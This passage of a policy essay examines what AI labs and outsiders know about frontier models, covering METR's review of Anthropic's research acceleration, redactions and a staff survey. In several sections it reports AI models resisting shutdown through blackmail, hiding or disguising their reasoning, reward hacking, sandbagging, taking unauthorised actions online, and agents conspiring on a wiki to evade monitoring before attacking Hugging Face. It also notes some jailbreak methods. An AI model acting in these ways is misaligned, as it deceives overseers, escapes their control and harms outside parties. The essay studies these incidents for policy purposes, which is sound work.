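Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more than METR had expected to get. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models. It relied on records and what staff told it, so it was unlikely to find an ability that had not shown up in Anthropic's own tests or its researchers' experience.

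METR's main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast these scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. It then combined the result with everything else it had seen to reach an overall judgement. The main estimates, as Bot Mutiny reports them, are these:

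| What METR estimated | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, relative to the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Growth in AECI scores for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the data |
| The same growth, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | METR offers two explanations for the lower figure |
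| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80 per cent | A guess, with substantial uncertainty |

On these figures, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The confidence interval makes the estimate look firmer than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it leaves out the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration. Most of the METR team judged a doubling likely, based partly on other evidence.

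Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR suggested two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make a return to normal look like a spurt. However, the scores of newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Benchmarks reward tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to messier work.

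METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 most of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Bot Mutiny reports that staff saw "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

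### How a twelvefold speed-up can double progress

In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how staff could be 12 times faster while progress only doubles. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

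Her calculation starts from the fact that models improve both because labs train them with more compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so research on methods has to go three times as fast. If methods had contributed two units out of three to begin with, they would now have to contribute five out of six, so the research would have to go two and a half times as fast.

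Finding better methods requires researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress on methods is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute is fixed, tripling the speed of this research takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI, she gets a range of about four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to around ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

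In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to holding experiment compute fixed, because a lab whose researchers have become much more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. In the model he uses, progress on methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes this research about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. Once he allows for a matching expansion of research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to less than half.

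Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had an incentive to do, whereas Anthropic knows how much its research compute grew. Publishing that figure would narrow the argument a good deal, though people could still disagree about the exponents. The public also lacks this figure when debating which laws would work. Tadepalli points out that if compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration, the case for laws that limit such compute becomes stronger.

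### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it redacted the confidential details because they could help competing labs move faster.

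Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public cannot tell what the check would have found.

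Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that Brinsa cites, McCandlish defended them as protecting commercial secrets that rivals could use to speed up their own research. This argument has some merit, because if the redacted passages explained how to double the pace of AI research, publishing them might speed up every other lab and so accelerate the process METR was worried about. But a company that cared only about its commercial lead would remove the same passages. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

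How much a company redacts seems to depend on the question. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. METR stated that none of the four had withheld anything important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly said so. A list of ways agents might misbehave is probably worth less to a competitor than an account of which research methods are working.

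Few people have the evidence. Cotra, for example, works for the organisation that did the assessment but did not see the unredacted version. She reports that her colleagues attribute most of the continuing acceleration to AI, and that Anthropic has redacted their reasons.

METR's dependence on the company could also affect what it writes. Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR criticised the redactions anyway, and none of this gives much reason to think that the doubling is wrong. But these conflicts of interest matter when nearly everyone else has to take the conclusion on trust.

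### Two versions of the August report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster and that Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into its main software. But the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

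Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Brinsa recounts that the company's central estimate was just below two and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

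According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a best guess, since its central estimate was below two, but readers of the public version could not have learned how close the call was. If a weather service announces that it does not expect a flood, a farmer deciding whether to move his cattle would still want to know that it puts the chance at 45 per cent. METR had the private version and extensive other data when it concluded, in its review of the August report, that the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

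### Who was surprised

METR's assessment changed some informed people's minds, which suggests that some important facts were not already available outside the labs. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might automate AI research and helped to write the International AI Safety Report, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised, and is improving faster. Cotra calls METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the field, had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

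Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks that other people shouldn't have been. Staff at the labs had been saying for some time that what they saw alarmed them, and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. His complaint is partly fair, but a company that says its research is accelerating is also advertising itself, and outsiders without its data have no good way to tell whether it is sincere. An assessment by people who had seen the records and took no money from the company was better evidence.

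Internal data also ruled out an explanation that public data allowed. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos models and otherwise carried on at the old pace. He had always doubted this but thought it a valid reading of the public record. It no longer fit the data once METR added the scores of unreleased models to the chart, which raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The difference between one jump and a lasting acceleration would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much time it had to act, but until November the data that could distinguish them were inside Anthropic.

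Anthropic had the data but was unsure how to interpret it. Its staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers, like its own, were significantly uncertain about what it showed overall. Anthropic had also drawn a conclusion from weak evidence before. In its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and partly by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The model was public by then, so outsiders could contribute evidence.

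### How far ahead the internal models are

There is little public evidence on how much more capable the labs' internal models are than the ones they sell. One estimate comes from dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, who used METR's chart of AECI scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter noticed that two of Anthropic's internal models have the same dates as public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Scores are rising at about 29 points a year, so the gap is about three weeks of progress.

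Three weeks probably understates the overall lead. dprkay infers from the matching dates that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about a wholly new model that staff use before the public has anything like it. If the public had to wait six months for an equally capable model, the gap at that pace would be about 14 points. Benchmarks may also hide part of the difference, since models that already get nearly everything right have little room to score higher. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's best task-based tests of research ability have reached this point.

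A lab can also do more with the same model than its customers can. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimates that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the compute that ordinary users have. The number is loose, but a company can set thousands of copies of a model to work on a problem, or let it reason for much longer than a customer would pay for.

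The Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, gives a much more dramatic picture. Her sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones. She points to results that the companies have made public. With the help of an unreleased research version of Claude, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

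The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. dprkay compared two pairs of Anthropic models up to October on an average of many benchmarks, while Axios's sources spoke in late November about the strongest models at two companies. A model could be three weeks ahead on average but much further ahead in mathematics or computer security. The largest lead in a dangerous field matters more for catastrophic risk than the average lead, and neither account measures that largest lead.

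### What employees told Axios

Mills published her report on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources said these models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

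The sources gave two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at collecting the reward by cheating, including by getting round safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". An outsider can follow both arguments but would need the lab's records to find out how often a particular unreleased model does these things.

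OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model so that it could improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that the internal models are much stronger or that they are hard to control.

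Anonymous testimony of this kind is weaker evidence than METR's assessment. Axios did not say how many "many employees" meant, and it published no test results. Worried staff are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, more than two dozen sources is a lot for a story about confidential work, and some of them had direct knowledge of what releasing the models could mean. They also disagreed about whether anyone can fix the problem, which would be surprising if the labs understood their own models well.

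Staff at both companies are also debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. This could prevent a good deal of misuse, but it would also remove the main way outsiders now catch up. When a lab releases a model, academics, rival companies and millions of users start to learn what it can do and where it fails, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6. Mills mentions that companies might instead offer outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders could learn something from these products, but they would be testing what the lab had chosen to include, while the lab's own staff and the model's successors worked with the full version.

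## What the labs themselves do not know

A government that could read every file at every frontier lab would still lack some of the knowledge it needs, because nobody has it. The question of whether knowledge is dispersed or concentrated assumes that somebody has it. That assumption holds in Hayek's examples, where somebody knows about the idle machine and the difficulty is getting that fact to whoever could use it.

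A lab usually knows many facts about a model it has trained, such as its test scores. It is often much less sure what those facts imply about how dangerous the model is, and it knows least about how its next model will behave.

### What a test result means

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. A control group could use the internet, while another group used Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average and the control group 25 per cent, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the ratio that would require stronger safeguards, though it applied them to this model anyway. All the participants hit critical failures.

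These facts are fairly precise, but Anthropic wrote that it still had significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 and its later models posed. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, which here means the ability to turn theory into practice. The company also had to test its models on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Nobody can tell from a good mark on a written plan whether the person who wrote it could complete months of laboratory work, and a regulator with all of Anthropic's records would be just as unsure.

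A perfect score on a safety test can mislead if the model knows it is being tested. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had realised that it was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can detect this. One copy of a model turns the model's internal numbers into a sentence, and another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from that sentence. The researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so.

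METR raised the same worry in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more.

### Gaps in the science

Bengio and colleagues list several things that no lab can yet do reliably, including training a model to behave as its developers intend. The mathematical goal of training, such as predicting the next word, only partly matches the real goal of a helpful and accurate product. Safety training added later may not cover every kind of request. Researchers have got past safeguards by writing in a language rare in the training data, or by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

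Researchers also often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, since a model spreads information across billions or trillions of parameters. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, relies on major simplifying assumptions. Tests can mislead too, because a model can find shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, and in experiments some models have underperformed when tested. Bengio and colleagues add that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low. Products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

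These gaps remained open in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, but has shifted over the past year towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team made a similar change.

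Anthropic shifted partly because reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey notes that OpenAI reported a similar decline between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In this respect, the labs may come to know less about each new model than they knew about the last.

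Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons (a network's basic computing units), even in models with trillions of parameters. When he and others first studied an early image model, they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the design, they can easily interpret at least 99 per cent. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work but points out that outsiders do not know whether the techniques apply to lab models with unpublished designs. Even if they do, knowing what each neuron responds to is not the same as knowing what the whole model will do in an untested situation.

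### Whether good behaviour carries over

Lindsey's team also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so a lab that corrects a fault in one setting cannot assume the fault is gone elsewhere.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives a detailed example. Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic did not know why at first. Its researchers now think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, while in the dilemmas the models acted on their own with software tools.

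The obvious remedy was to train the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptation only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. But this sort of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. A lab can therefore end up knowing less than before, because the original test no longer reveals a problem that is still there.

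The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which it advised users who faced dilemmas of their own. This matched the improvement from their largest set of direct examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Some alignment training does generalise, but Kutasov and colleagues described several of their results as surprising, and they found out which methods would generalise by testing them.

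*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides stronger evidence for optimism. AI agents developed remedies for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best remedies also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure their progress because each fault already had a public benchmark, and nobody can build a benchmark for a fault that nobody has noticed.

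People with inside knowledge draw different conclusions about future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. In *Alignment is not solved*, another Anthropic researcher is encouraged by progress on current models because they may soon be able to do alignment research. The two disagree mainly about what will happen when models become much more capable, and Anthropic has no observations of that.

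### Sixteen answers

By February 2026, Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had "saturated" most of the company's automated tests of whether it could automate AI research, according to a company statement quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026). The model scored too well for these tests to rule out that ability, so Anthropic's risk report relied mainly on asking its staff.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, which sixteen people answered. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could directly replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at an alarming 40 per cent had to tick the same box as someone who thought it impossible. METR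 suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any number.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of these exchanges. People may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

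The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. It began by telling staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments with programmers had also made it doubt such self-assessments, especially respondents' guesses about the most anyone could get out of a model they had not used for long.

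METR thought the argument would have been incomplete even with a perfect survey, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields without explicitly arguing that AI would automate that research first. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. The survey did establish that 15 people eventually ticked the lowest box, though its readers disagreed about what this implied.

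### Divided knowledge inside a lab and between labs

*The Memo* also quotes Anthropic's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity, which ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100. Some of this variation is guesswork, but some may be real, since a person who writes routine code all day may gain much more than one who decides which experiments to run. An accurate estimate of one person's gain can therefore be wrong for the company as a whole.

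Such divisions can be dangerous. In three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that had mistakenly given them access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. It attributes the incidents also to two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which Anthropic had already described in earlier system cards. The information about the models was therefore available, but nobody could have foreseen these incidents from it without also knowing about the other company's misconfiguration.

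This resembles Hayek's problem on a small scale, because the facts are specific to a time and place and different people hold them. Summaries also lose some of these facts. For example, the statement that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold left out the missing answer and the five people who had first answered differently.

Managers can do much to gather knowledge that is scattered within a lab. They can order staff to report incidents, search the logs and bring teams together. Anthropic gave an internal stress-testing team, and its technical employees more broadly, access to the passages it had removed from the public version of its sabotage report. But managers still have to know which questions to ask, and staff may hesitate to report bad news, particularly when it could delay a release. If nobody at the lab knows how the next model will behave, managers cannot learn it from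 their staff.

Rival labs have no common management. One company can test another's released models, but it cannot search the other's internal logs. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from October 2026 on unintended actions in the company's own tests and internal use, but this does not show how often similar things happen at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. Bengio and colleagues write that developers, the businesses that deploy their models and infrastructure providers share information only in fragments, and that the lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge whether safety practices work.

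Pooling observations matters most for rare events. Suppose that a serious kind of failure happens independently about once a year at each of five labs. In any given year, each lab has a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of seeing no cases, and a lab that sees only one may dismiss it as a fluke. Together, the five would expect five cases, with a less than 1 per cent chance (e⁻⁵) of seeing none. If they shared their observations, they would know that the failure was common, but as things stand nobody knows. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models seem to process information similarly, so these models may well fail in similar ways.

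### Two conclusions from the same ignorance

Opponents of regulation often argue that nobody should try to direct AI's development because nobody knows where it is going. Someone who fears a catastrophe can use the same uncertainty to argue that development should not go ahead.

The argument against steering resembles Hayek's but lacks his premise that the "man on the spot" knows something the minister does not. If the lab does not know how its next model will behave either, leaving the decision to the lab makes use of no better knowledge. The International Center for Law & Economics is right that no regulator knows what AI should become, but no chief executive knows that either.

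People often find things out by trying them, as someone following Kirzner could reply. METR wrote that it was more confident that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, and nobody could have had that evidence without a release. But this way of learning works only if the first serious mistake is small enough to recover from. Anyone relying on it needs reason to believe in advance that the mistake will be that small, and nobody knows whether it will be.

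The argument against proceeding, by contrast, would rule out too much. Nobody can exclude every possible disaster from a new technology, and stopping has unknown consequences too. It could delay valuable medicines, and a careful company that stops alone may lose its market to a less careful one. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which acting too early and waiting too long both have drawbacks.

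The same evidence about a risk can let a lab continue or make it stop, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that a year's delay would prevent a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefits of going ahead now. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that informed people can defend any figure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The lab goes ahead if a government must prove that the chance is above 1 in 1,000 before stepping in, but stops if the lab must prove that the chance is below that before continuing.

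Neither conclusion therefore follows from ignorance alone, because each also needs a premise about who has to prove what. While the science is this weak, that premise largely decides the outcome, since neither labs nor governments can quantify how safe or dangerous a model is. The law already assigns the burden of proof differently for different products. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but a furniture maker can usually sell a new chair without approval. Where the burden falls depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, who would be harmed and who can most easily produce the evidence. The amount of proof required can also vary, so that a lab would have to show much more before letting a model run its research than before letting it sort invoices.

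## What people outside the labs know

Frontier labs have most of the facts about their own models, but they know much less about the places where those models could do harm. A hospital's network manager knows which of its scanners run on ten-year-old software. A clerk at a chemical supplier may notice that a new customer has ordered an odd combination of materials. Lab staff are not in a position to learn either fact. In 2026, outsiders also discovered dangerous behaviour by AI agents that the lab running them had misjudged or kept quiet about.

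### Harm depends on how people use a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people usually cannot tell whether a model is safe without knowing who will use it, where and for what. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to look at a document. The harm is in the document, which the model doesn't have when it writes the email. A developer could prevent the model from helping only by making it refuse to write ordinary work emails too. An email scanner does better because it can check the link or attachment.

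Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. They wrote that information on how to create pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was everything else, such as getting raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the weapon. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary biology, so a model that never helped a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong at the points where attackers use a model's output, such as inboxes and social media sites.

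This resembles Hayek's argument against central planning, with the lab as the planner. Whether a request is dangerous depends on local facts that the lab cannot see, so the argument counts against leaving safety to the labs as well as to a ministry.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed a broader theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a capability, such as a language model, from the products that companies build with it, such as a code editor, and from the gradual spread of those products. A few people then start making simple apps with the editor, and society may take much longer to adapt to it. If AI has its effects only through all these stages,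 the hospitals, schools and firms that adopt it will discover much of what goes wrong, and they will often have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had already used a similar argument against licensing AI development in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who demanded such a guarantee would have to stop people from using the full model directly. The public would get a restricted service while a few companies kept full access, and those companies would then know more than everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them.

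Howard preferred regulating risky applications, such as those in medicine, and requiring people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also favoured open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Specialists in computer security, bioweapons and social engineering could then look for threats and work on defences, rather than leaving this to a handful of people at a company.

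He was right to worry about information asymmetry, although cost and commercial secrecy have produced most of it without the licences he opposed. His claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, is weaker. In July 2026 a research model that OpenAI never meant to release attacked another company's systems during a test. If testing a model counts as using it, then dangerous use can begin inside the lab, before there are any customers, and rules about medical applications would not prevent it.

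Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. They still wanted people to test models, as an early warning of what attackers might soon be able to do. They thought outsiders should lead these tests, because a developer that finds its model can automate hacking would have to admit to releasing it knowingly, and so is better off not finding out. They also complained that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring catches misuse. Their proposals therefore depend partly on information that the labs hold. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to their essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

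Anthropic's bioweapons trial partly supports them. Claude Opus 4 added to what was freely available on the internet, but everyone's plans still had critical failures, which fits the view that information is only a small part of the task.

The argument from use is most convincing for a catastrophe that requires many steps in the outside world, because a supplier, a network manager or the police might interrupt any of them. It is much less convincing for internal deployment, because a model that sabotages a lab's own research may have no outside users.

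### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders also need local knowledge, and an Anthropic project suggests how much. In early April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic wrote that finding flaws used to be the slow part of software security, but that the slow part was now verifying, disclosing and fixing them.

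Much of this software is open-source, so anyone can read the code, and small groups of maintainers often look after it. Openwall (2026), a site about open-source security, quoted figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. The company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that maintainers had fixed, or 6 per cent. Many of the reports must have been recent, because Glasswing was less than two months old, but the model was still finding flaws much faster than people were fixing them.

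A maintainer who receives such a report first has to check that the flaw is real and exploitable. Then she has to fix it without breaking the programs that depend on her code. Suppose a payroll system in another country relies on the faulty way her software reads dates. She may remember this from a complaint five years ago, but Anthropic has no reason to know it. Once she publishes the fix, thousands of organisations have to install it, and each has its own reasons for delay. A hospital, for example, may have a scanner that nobody can restart during clinic hours. Hayek had facts of this sort in mind, and they differ for each of the 281 projects.

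Delay at this last stage has become more dangerous. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so users are exposed until they install it. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* (October 2026) that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. This worked for six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each time.

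Some security specialists doubt Anthropic's account of Glasswing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it odd that hardly anyone had fixed the flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months and found many discrepancies, including misleading dates, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. VulnCheck still considered AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws. Outsiders cannot check the total of 10,000, but maintainers can check the reports about their own software, and what they learn is also dispersed knowledge.

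Project Glasswing is good evidence that a lab cannot defend the world's software by itself. But the maintainers, who knew the code best, had not found the flaws that Anthropic's tool found, and Anthropic decided who could use the tool first. In June it added about 150 organisations to the project after working with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

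The maintainers' knowledge is also of limited use in deciding when Anthropic should release such a model to everyone. A maintainer can estimate how long she needs to fix her own software, but she can't tell how many flaws the model would find in other software, which is needed to judge the risk of a worldwide wave of cyberattacks. A sensible decision would use both her estimate and the lab's test results.

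### Who noticed OpenAI's agents

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, neither of which the company intended, are the best evidence that outsiders notice problems. In one, agents working on timed research tasks used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, to exchange answers and advice on avoiding human monitoring. In the other, agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

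OpenAI published a timeline of the attack in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and more detail in an accompanying technical report. The victim's account is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). For the wiki, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises the findings of the researchers who discovered the agents' posts. Together they give this sequence:

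| Date in 2026 | The wiki | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents start posting on DseWiki on 24 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and clears them up as spam | |
| 22 June | The agents stop, apart from a brief return in early July | |
| 27 June | | OpenAI's responders trace an alert to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
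| 5 July | | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut the service down; testing resumes on 7 July |
| 9–13 July | | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 20 July | | OpenAI realises that they were probably its own |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |
| Late August | Independent researchers find the posts | OpenAI publishes its full report on 26 August |
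| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters tell the public | |
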